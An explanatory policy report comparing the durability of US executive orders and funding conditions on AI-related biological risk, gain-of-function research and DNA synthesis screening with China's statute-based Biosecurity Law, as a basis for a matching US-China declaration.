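# How durable are US executive biosecurity rules and China's Biosecurity Law as a basis for matching commitments?

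## What is being compared, and why would it matter for a promise between the two governments?

The United States and China both restrict research and trade that could help someone make a biological weapon, but they use different legal tools. China has a national Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021. The United States has no single equivalent law. Most of its recent rules on dangerous pathogen research, synthetic DNA orders and the biological risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are in executive orders, which are written instructions from the president to federal agencies, and in funding conditions, which bind only those who accept federal money. President Donald Trump revoked or replaced several of these rules in 2025 and 2026.

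The difference matters to diplomacy because the two governments have begun to talk about AI and are likely to discuss biological misuse. AI tools without safeguards can guide a non-expert step by step through obtaining materials and making a harmful agent, according to an analysis from Brookings, a Washington think tank. AI tools for designing proteins and viral vectors may also help someone make a pathogen more transmissible or more lethal. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said future talks could cover the spread of biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. If the talks lead to a promise on AI and biological weapons, each government will have to guess whether the other will keep its promise after the officials who made it leave office.

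### What a matching declaration would be

A matching declaration is a pair of public statements in which two governments each promise the same conduct without signing a treaty. The nearest precedent is from November 2024, when President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The White House stated this publicly, and an official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed it, as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. This was China's first such statement, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2024).

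Even this short text took more than a year to negotiate, according to Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) attributes the delay to Chinese scepticism about American risk-reduction proposals and to the fact that China would have to break with Russia, which had opposed similar language elsewhere.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue that the two governments negotiated the timing and setting of the Biden-Xi statement on AI and nuclear weapons, but that each had its own reasons for the policy and would have kept humans in control whatever the other did. They call the statement a "mutual declaration" and suggest it as a model for anything that comes out of the current talks. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear*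 noted that the statement was not binding, and Biden had about two months left in office when it was made.

The two governments' versions of such a declaration may use different words. When they announced their AI dialogue in September 2026, the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text used "AI Dialogue", according to quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). That difference matters little, but a difference in wording would matter more if one government promised to prevent the misuse of AI in biology and the other promised only to oppose it. When Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in military decisions that use AI, neither side put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so there are no paired texts to compare.

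A declaration on AI and biological weapons could contain either of two different promises. The first is that a government will restrain its own programmes. James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), describes a political commitment not to do research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons. He thinks it would need the personal backing of the American, Chinese and Russian presidents, which he considers unlikely. His alternative is an agreement on technical thresholds, like those for range and payload in missile export controls, but he doubts that anyone understands AI well enough yet to write them.

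The other promise is that a government will control what companies, laboratories and customers do on its territory. The newsletter ChinaTalk proposes DNA synthesis screening as a promise of this kind. Makers of synthetic DNA and RNA would check each order, and the customer who placed it, for signs of danger. Washington would require this of American firms and Beijing of Chinese firms, and each could point to its domestic rules as evidence. ChinaTalk calls this "demonstrated cooperation", in which each side does something it wants to do anyway and shows proof. By contrast, in "contingent cooperation", such as most arms control, a side that holds back loses ground if the other cheats.

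The durability of domestic rules matters much more for the second promise. A government needs no new legislation to keep a promise of restraint, because it can simply not run a weapons programme. But it cannot keep a promise about what private firms do unless some rule applies to those firms and stays in force. If the rule lapses, the promised conduct lapses too, even if no official meant to break the promise.

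### What the Biological Weapons Convention already requires

Both governments have been bound by a treaty on biological weapons for decades. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. The United States has been a party from the start. China acceded on 15 November 1984, and the treaty had 189 parties in December 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026).

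Article I forbids each party to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with weapons and equipment for delivering them. The ban depends on purpose and covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it would include an agent designed by an AI system. A government that used AI to build a biological weapon would therefore break the BWC today, even without any declaration. Article III also bans helping anyone else to acquire such weapons.

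Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention matters most for comparing domestic law. It obliges each party to take any measures necessary, under its own constitutional processes, to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Each party chooses its own measures. The treaty does not mention DNA orders or AI models, and it does not require a statute where a lesser instrument would be enough. A matching declaration could specify some of what the treaty leaves open.

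The BWC also has no formal verification mechanism. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, describes how the United States rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001, arguing that a cheating state could still hide a good deal of work at sites it had no duty to declare. China's foreign ministry regrets that those negotiations failed and still calls verification the most effective way to ensure compliance. Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, treats this pledge as an unexpected opening. For now, neither government can inspect the other under the treaty, so each has to rely on what it can observe from outside, and the other's domestic law is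 a large part of that.

### Who can undo each kind of rule

US oversight of the life sciences combines federal law, federal guidance and self-governance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). No overarching statute with enforceable penalties covers laboratory safety and security. The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may possess, use and transfer certain pathogens and toxins. Most other federal policy does not apply to privately funded research.

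China's rules also exist at several levels. The table sorts each country's instruments by the body that can legally remove them.

| Country | Instrument | Who can undo it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Statute | Both houses of Congress with the president's signature, or two-thirds of each house over a veto | The law behind the Federal Select Agent Program |
| United States | Regulation made by notice and comment | The agency that issued it, after it publishes a proposal, takes public comments and gives reasons | The regulations that list the select agents |
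| United States | Executive order | The sitting president, alone | Executive Order 14292 of May 2025, on biological research |
| United States | Funding condition | The agency that awards the money, often by a simple notice | The 2024 framework on where federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA |
| China | Law | The National People's Congress (NPC) or its Standing Committee | The Biosecurity Law |
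| China | State Council regulation | The State Council; the NPC Standing Committee can annul one that conflicts with a law | The 2024 regulations on exports of dual-use items |
| China | Ministry rule | The ministry that issued it; the State Council can alter or annul it | The science ministry's 2023 rules on human genetic resources |
| China | Party document | The Communist Party body that issued it, or a higher one | The 2022 opinions on the ethics of science and technology, issued jointly with the State Council's office |

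Laws at the same level are not equally hard to change in the two countries. Repealing an American statute requires the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, who are all elected separately, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. The NPC Standing Committee, which passes and amends most Chinese statutes between the yearly sessions of the full NPC, can change a law such as the Biosecurity Law by a majority vote of its members, and China's president has no veto.

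If an American agency repeals a regulation without good reasons, an affected company or citizen can sue, and a court may restore the rule. Chinese ministries often publish drafts for comment, as American agencies do, but Chinese law does not let anyone sue directly to overturn a regulation or ministry rule, or to restore one that a ministry has dropped.

Executive orders and funding conditions can be changed quickly. In May 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, withdrew its notice on a new research policy two days after an executive order required the White House science office to revise or replace that policy. Some funding conditions are harder to remove because Congress has written them into a statute or an agency has put them in a regulation. A rule's label therefore gives only a rough idea of how durable it is, and one also has to check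 the legal authority behind it.

Chinese Communist Party documents have no American equivalent. They are not formally state law, but the Party leads the bodies that make the law, and its members hold nearly all senior posts in them. A Party document can therefore determine what a ministry does before any statute changes.

Statutes in both countries also leave much of their detail to implementing rules, which are the regulations, lists and guidance that ministries or agencies use to put a statute or order into effect. China's controls on exports of biological equipment show that statutes and implementing rules can change at different times. According to its foreign ministry, China issued a regulation and a control list in 2002, revised the list in 2006, passed an Export Control Law in 2020, and brought in new regulations and a new list in 2024. How long "the Chinese rule" has lasted therefore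 depends on whether the phrase refers to the law, the regulations or the list.

### Durability and credibility

Durability is how long a rule stays in force and unchanged when those in office would prefer to change it. A rule that nobody has wanted to change has therefore not shown any durability yet. Credibility is how far a partner expects a promise to be kept. That expectation can rest on law, past behaviour, visible self-interest or inspection.

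A rule can be durable without making a promise credible. The Soviet Union ratified the BWC in 1975 and never withdrew, so its legal obligation lasted as long as the state did. During those years it ran a very large secret biological weapons programme, and from about 1980 American officials openly doubted its compliance. A promise with no law behind it may still be believed if the partner can see that the other side has its own reasons to keep it, which is how MacCarthy and Schonander understand the 2024 nuclear statement.

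Some specialists would say that credibility in this sense is the wrong concern. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues for "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does, and binding agreements are a bonus. He considers trust between the two unrealistic and unnecessary. If he is right, a broken American promise would harm China less than it would under an arms control deal, because China's own conduct would not have depended on it.

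That weakens the case for caring about legal form but does not remove it. Sheehan also wants each side to learn what safeguards the other has, and domestic rules are among the easiest to see. At least one Chinese state outlet has treated American domestic regulation as a test of American seriousness. In a post before the September 2026 talks, quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the broadcaster CCTV demanded that the United States first prove its rules "equally effective against its own companies". The post was about AI firms in general, not biology, and a single post is thin evidence of what Chinese negotiators think. Lewis thinks legislation helps only if it makes Washington's proposals more credible.

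### The argument to be tested

The case for regarding China as the firmer partner has five steps. Each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. **American rules on AI-related biological risk, pathogen research and DNA orders rest mainly on executive action.** This needs an inventory of the rules with the legal authority for each, including the duties that Congress has put into statute, since those count against the claim.

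2. **The US government reversed those rules.** The evidence here is the text and date of each revocation, together with whatever replaced it. A rule that gives way to a stricter one is a different case from a rule that simply lapses, and a missed deadline for a replacement is different again.

3. **China's rules rest on statute.** It is not enough that a statute exists. The Biosecurity Law and its implementing rules would have to impose duties on the matters a declaration would cover. DNA orders are an obvious place to check, because China, like the United States, has no mandatory national screening regime, according to ChinaTalk.

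4. **Statutes last longer than executive action.** This calls for figures on how long each kind of instrument survives, preferably after a change of leadership. Most readily available figures are likely to come from democracies with competitive elections, so there must also be some reason to think that they apply to a legislature under one ruling party.

5. **China's promise is therefore the firmer one.** This does not follow from the first four steps alone, because they concern domestic rules and the conclusion concerns a promise to a foreign government. The missing link is evidence that a durable domestic rule makes a government more likely to keep its word abroad, and that partners see it that way. For the American side, that means looking for signs that Chinese officials noticed the reversals and trusted Washington less because of them.

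## Which US rules on AI and biological risk were revoked in 2025?

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the main federal rule on AI and biological risk, which Biden had signed in October 2023. The revocation ended AI developers' duty to report to the government on their most powerful models, and no mandatory federal duty has replaced it. Most of the order's other work on biology was either finished by then or carried on in another form.

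### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing or intended to develop "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The definition's first example was a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

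Each company had to report its training plans, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers that determine a model's responses) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to include any results on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop or acquire biological weapons. Section 4.2 required only reporting and did not stop a company from releasing a model that did badly on a test.

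The Commerce Department was supposed to decide which models were large enough to report, and the order set interim thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA sequences, it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's CSET, noted that biological models would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones. A chatbot trained on ordinary text came under the higher threshold, regardless of its capabilities in biology.

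Commerce ran a pilot survey of developers in 2024 but did not issue a permanent regulation. Its Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, in September 2024. The draft would have required quarterly reports, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Public comments closed on 11 October 2024, a little over three months before Biden left office.

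Commerce does not appear to have adopted the rule. In February 2026 an online tracker of federal documents still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security text as a proposal, which is weak evidence that the department never formally withdrew it. Whether it did matters little in practice, because a proposed rule is not binding. A final rule would have been harder to revoke than the order.

The Defense Production Act gave Biden the power to demand these reports, but Congress had not required him to use it, so the reporting duty depended on the president's choice. A later president could impose the duty again under the same authority, as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

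### How Trump revoked it

Trump revoked Biden's order through a one-line entry in Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Executive Order 14148 opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy, and it rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. In March 2025 Trump notified Congress of the revocation, citing the emergency powers laws used for another part of Biden's order, according to the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025).

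Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Trump dealt with that three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). He told three White House advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that stood in the way of American AI dominance. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions where the law allowed. The order set no deadline for the review and did not require anyone to publish the results, so a foreign government could not tell from the text which of Biden's measures were still in effect.

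Many of the tasks had deadlines well before January 2025. In October 2024 the Biden White House announced that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, though this was the administration's own account. The table shows what happened to the main tasks related to biology.

| What the order called for | Due | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from AI developers to Commerce | From January 2024 | Ended with the revocation |
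| A Homeland Security report to the president on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | April 2024 | Finished in 2024 |
| A National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Contract by February 2024 | Continued after the revocation and came out in March 2025 |
| A framework for screening DNA orders | April 2024 | Finished in 2024 and outlived the order |
| Guidance and benchmarks for testing AI models, including for biosecurity | July 2024 | Partly published in 2024; the government kept testing models |
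| Energy Department tools for testing models for biological and other threats | July 2024 | Unclear how much of the work continued |
| Security reviews of federal data that could help someone make such weapons | About January 2025 | Unclear how many agencies finished |
| A national security memorandum on AI | Draft by July 2024 | Biden signed it in October 2024 as a separate document, so revoking the order did not cancel it |

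The revocation clearly ended only one item in the table, the reporting duty, which was also the only one that bound AI companies directly. A finished report cannot be revoked, and an agency can continue a testing programme without an order requiring it.

### The administration's reasons

The White House objected mainly to the burden on companies. In its January 2025 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), it complained of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership in technology. Executive Order 14179 added a concern about "ideological bias or engineered social agendas" in AI systems. In December 2025, Trump called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

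The reporting duty alone doesn't easily explain the complaint about burden. Very few companies were training models above 10^26 operations in January 2025, and those companies had to provide information but didn't have to seek permission. But Biden's order had dozens of other provisions, on subjects from labelling AI-generated content to visas, and the White House was objecting to the whole order.

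Executive Order 14179 does not mention biology. The White House rejected mandatory rules for dealing with biological risks, but did not argue that the risks were exaggerated. Outside specialists seem to have thought the administration could still be persuaded to keep parts of the programme. In March 2025 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked the administration to preserve the DNA screening framework and to have the government's AI testing institute, "or its equivalent", develop ways to test models for biosecurity weaknesses.

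### The AI Action Plan and the renamed testing centre

Executive Order 14179 called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) followed in July. Its section "Invest in Biosecurity" recommends requiring institutions with federal research money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and enforcing that requirement. Biden's order had suggested that a supplier's own attestation could be enough, so the plan proposed stricter enforcement than the policy it replaced.

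The plan also recommends that the government test the most advanced AI models for national security risks, including biological ones. The job went to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration had set up as the AI Safety Institute and Commerce renamed in June 2025. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* welcomed the testing as important and said that Biden's national security memorandum had included a similar provision.

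This continuity is incomplete because most of the models CAISI would test under the plan are large language models. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes that these carry different biosecurity risks from models built specifically for biology. Biden's lower threshold of 10^23 operations had targeted the specialised models. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has since recommended in *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* that CAISI also test biological design tools and that Congress increase CAISI's funding.

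The plan only makes recommendations to federal agencies, and CAISI tests models only when their developers agree, so neither binds companies. A president can drop the plan without formally revoking it, and an agency can let a recommendation lapse by doing nothing. The commerce secretary, who renamed the centre, could also reassign its work.

### The 2026 order on working with AI companies

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. An earlier draft had provided for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Less than two weeks before signing,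 Trump had postponed a ceremony for a similar order because he feared it would weaken America's technological lead, Newsday (2026) reported.

Trump's new AI order does not mention biology. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, based on their cyber capabilities. A model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not qualify. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), from the trade news site PPC Land, therefore overstates the return, at least for biology, when it describes the order as a full circle in 17 months.

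The framework could go further than the order, but the administration has not published it. Officials discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in August 2026, and smaller AI companies were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to release the text (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The secrecy would also hinder a matching declaration, because China could not check an American promise against an unpublished document.

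Executive Order 14409 instructs federal agencies, and developers can choose whether to take part. Any president can revoke it, and under its last section no one can enforce it in court. Trump also wrote that nothing in the section on advanced models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Agencies therefore cannot cite the order as grounds for a licensing scheme, but a later president or Congress could still create one. Biden's order had not required licences either. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts Biden's "top-down" regulation with the Trump administration's work alongside industry.

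### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which brought biology back into the text. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use for dangers in areas including biosecurity, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports.

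The accord partly overlaps with Biden's reporting duty, but companies send the results to their own boards instead of the Commerce Department, which received them under Biden's order. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply and produce results on biological risk that no one could compare.

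The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Any of the six companies can stop complying without breaking a law, and companies that did not sign have promised nothing. The text says it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into legislation. Crowell & Moring point out that Biden also started with voluntary promises from AI companies, in July and September 2023, and that Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, a bill that includes many of the accord's principles.

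The administration did at least follow up by meeting the signatories on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Outsiders can check whether they meet these deadlines, but the only penalty for missing one is harm to their reputation.

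The Super Intelligence Force could still lead to binding rules. Trump created this group of senior officials in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it has 120 days to recommend the federal government's role in regulating AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a study of AI risks that includes biosecurity, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The force can only make recommendations, so any new duty on companies would still need a statute, a regulation or another executive order.

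## What happened to the US rules on pathogen research and DNA orders?

The Trump administration replaced both of the Biden administration's 2024 rules on biological research, one on risky pathogen experiments and one on orders for synthetic DNA. Both replacements are stricter, but their force depends on federal funding. They came about 11 and 15 months after Trump's deadlines. In the meantime, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) paused the most dangerous pathogen work, and the old DNA rule formally stayed in effect.

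### The 2024 research policy

In May 2024 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, released a policy on two kinds of research. "Dual-use research of concern" is legitimate work whose results someone could misuse to cause serious harm. Research on "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential" includes experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. According to the Congressional Research Service, separate policies had covered the two categories, and the 2024 policy put them under one system of review. The policy made oversight of such research a condition of funding but did not ban the research.

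Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In January 2025 NIH told its grantees how it would apply the policy. On 5 May, the day before the policy was due to take effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292.

### Executive Order 14292

In the order, which the White House published as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, Trump accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight and of funding life-science research in China. The order defines dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more harmful or more transmissible and that could have significant consequences for society. The work must also seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to drugs, changing which species it can infect,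 or recreating an extinct agent.

Trump ordered some steps to begin immediately. OSTP had to write guidance for ending federal funding of this research by foreign entities in "countries of concern", for which the order gives China as its example. OSTP also had to write guidance for suspending the research at home, at least until a new research policy was ready. The remaining tasks had deadlines, which ran from 5 May 2025:

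- Within 90 days, by 3 August 2025, OSTP had to revise or replace the 2024 framework on DNA orders.
- Within 120 days, by 2 September 2025, it had to revise or replace the 2024 research policy.
- Within 180 days, by 1 November 2025, it had to develop and implement a strategy for risky research without federal funding, including DNA screening outside federally funded work. If the government lacked the legal powers for this, OSTP had to send the president a proposal for legislation by the same date.

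Executive Order 14292 did not revoke either of the 2024 documents, whereas Trump had revoked Biden's AI order outright. Until the replacements arrived, the rules for a given laboratory depended largely on what its funding agency did.

### What applied to pathogen research in the gap

NIH withdrew its January notice on the 2024 policy. In its *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 7 May, it also stopped accepting new applications for dangerous gain-of-function research and told grantees to look for such work among their current projects. A second notice, on terminating or suspending the research, took effect on 18 June, according to the University of Maine's *New NIH “Dangerous Gain-of-Function” Research Requirements for Notification, Suspension, or Termination* (2025).

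NIH therefore never put the 2024 policy into practice. It instead paused the most dangerous experiments, which is stricter than reviewing them. The rules are less clear for dual-use research that did not meet the new definition. Older federal policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017 had covered some of that research, but NIH did not say in its May notice whether they still applied.

The Congressional Research Service found that only NIH had issued guidance on the order by 9 May 2025. On a literal reading, the 2024 policy took effect for other agencies' grantees on 6 May, because nobody had revoked it. But NIH was already calling it a "proposed" policy, and a university with grants from several agencies could reasonably have been unsure which rules to follow.

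The Federal Select Agent Program continued throughout, so a laboratory that held a listed pathogen still had to comply with its regulations.

### The July 2026 research policy

The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, is dated 20 July 2026. The administration released it on 28 July, 329 days after the deadline.

The policy prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Agencies may still fund "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. They may do so only after an independent review body has checked that the work does not fall under the ban. A single body is to review such work for the whole government.

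A researcher who wants federal money must first state in writing whether the proposed work meets either definition. If it might, the researcher and an institutional committee that includes at least five scientific experts prepare a risk-benefit analysis. If a funding agency is interested in the proposal, it then asks them for a fuller assessment and a plan to reduce the risks, and passes both to the review body. The body should normally make its recommendation within 90 days. If funded work may later have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the researcher must stop it immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours.

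Each year, the review body can also audit up to a quarter of the "negative attestations", the statements in which researchers say their proposals fall outside the policy. The audits give the government some way to catch researchers who wrongly exempt their own work.

In most respects the new policy is stricter than the one it replaced. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the agency's director, calls it the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new one covers research based on its possible consequences. The ban can therefore apply to work on an unlisted microbe. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research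 And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that institutions must check all their life-science research against the policy's definitions, including work that nobody had considered risky.

The policy is also broader than the order behind it. It adds research with a "substantial risk" of producing one of the outcomes, even if the researcher does not seek it. One outcome, making a host population more susceptible, now covers animals and plants as well as humans. The policy also covers creating mirror organisms, hypothetical life forms built from mirror-image versions of natural biological molecules.

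The ban's strictness in practice will depend on judgement. Research counts as dangerous only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and reviewers should weigh those consequences against any benefit for vaccines and treatments. Agencies can ask for a faster review in a declared emergency or for work critical to national security.

The policy arguably requires less transparency than Trump's order, which called for a public source of information about dangerous research programmes, including ones the government had stopped. The review body must publish an annual report on its recommendations, but institutions' reports on privately funded work go to the funding agency, which may treat them as confidential business information.

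Some infectious disease and biosafety experts think the ban goes too far and could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). Their objection matters for the policy's durability because it gives a later administration a respectable reason to loosen the ban.

The pause that NIH had begun in May 2025 continued under the policy. NIH said in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that suspended projects would stay suspended until the review body and NIH's own requirements were in place. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the review body, until 18 October 2026. It gives two different deadlines for agency guidance, 120 days (17 November 2026) in one section and 180 days (16 January 2027) in another. NIH worked to the earlier one. Even on that schedule, researchers whose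 projects might eventually qualify for funding faced a pause of about 18 months.

The policy covers AI narrowly. It applies when a researcher proposes to make or modify a dangerous agent that came from computer modelling. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including using software to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved. OSTP must convene a group of agencies to follow developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes this group as a new oversight body, but its only role under the policy is to monitor.

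### The 2024 framework for DNA orders

The DNA rule came separately, in the White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which Biden had requested in his AI order and OSTP released on 29 April 2024. Recipients of federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from suppliers that followed the framework. These requirements began on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. Trump signed Executive Order 14292 nine days later.

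According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *For Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, suppliers had to compare each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA or RNA, with those of pathogens and toxins that the government regulates. If they found a match, they had to check that the customer and the customer's institution had a legitimate need. They also had to report suspicious orders to authorities such as the FBI and keep screening records for at least three years.

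A second stage was due to start on 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then have to screen stretches of 50 nucleotides and look for customers who split a dangerous sequence across several orders. They would also have to try to detect sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity but do not come from a regulated agent. Makers of benchtop machines would have to build screening into their equipment.

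The framework's main weakness was that suppliers vouched for themselves. A supplier could qualify by posting a signed statement on its website, and it could choose its own screening software. The framework gave suppliers a financial reason to claim that they screened but included no independent test of the claim. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, an executive in the DNA synthesis business, describes the industry's shared screening protocol as "largely an honor system". He argues that a company that skips the checks may win the order because screening costs money and sometimes means turning a customer away.

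### Did the framework stay in force?

The framework appears to have remained in force until November 2026, although agencies left researchers to work this out from scattered notices.

When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, he removed the instruction for agencies to write the framework into their grants. But some agencies had already done so. The Department of Energy's letter *Implementation of the Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) told grants officers to require recipients to buy from suppliers that attested to the framework, and was to remain in effect "until superseded or canceled". Revoking the order did not release recipients who accepted an award with that term, because the award itself bound them.

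Executive Order 14292 did not suspend the framework either. The federal health department's preparedness office (ASPR) wrote in *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that agencies would revise or replace the framework, but did not say that the requirements had stopped. In its notice of 7 May, NIH withdrew only its own implementation of the research policy and did not mention DNA orders. After the order, Rutgers University in New Jersey still presented the framework to its researchers as a funding requirement.

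The order told agencies to make sure that researchers bought from suppliers that followed the "updated" framework, but for 18 months no updated framework existed. During that period, a new grant required screening only if the agency kept using its old terms. In its letter, the Energy Department told its officers to use them, but other agencies may have acted differently.

The stage dated 13 October 2026 also seems to have formally taken effect. The Energy Department had written the date into its instructions. On 2 October, Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, told lawyers that suppliers would have to start catching sequences that were dangerous because of their function, a harder technical standard, and that the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to do this. Only 23 days later, the White House replaced the framework, which left agencies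 little time to enforce the new stage.

### How NSTM-6 works

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), 459 days after the deadline of 3 August 2025. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, describes the policy's main provisions in its analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

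Recipients of federal life-science funding, and anyone they pass that funding to, may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must check every order of 50 nucleotides or more against a list of dangerous sequences, using a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST, the federal agency that develops measurement and technical standards, will maintain both the list and the algorithm for deciding what belongs on it.

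NIST will also test suppliers and screeners by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A screener that flags an order must report it directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and the supplier must report any concern it cannot resolve. The screener's report makes it harder for a supplier to ignore a warning in order to keep a sale.

Benchtop machines need separate treatment because a laboratory that owns one no longer has to order its DNA. NSTM-6 requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised. It allows limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

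The table compares the two rules.

| | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 |
|---|---|---|
| How a supplier qualifies | Signs its own statement | Obtains certification |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from 13 October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice | A screener verified by NIST |
| Who reports suspicious orders | Supplier | Supplier and screener |
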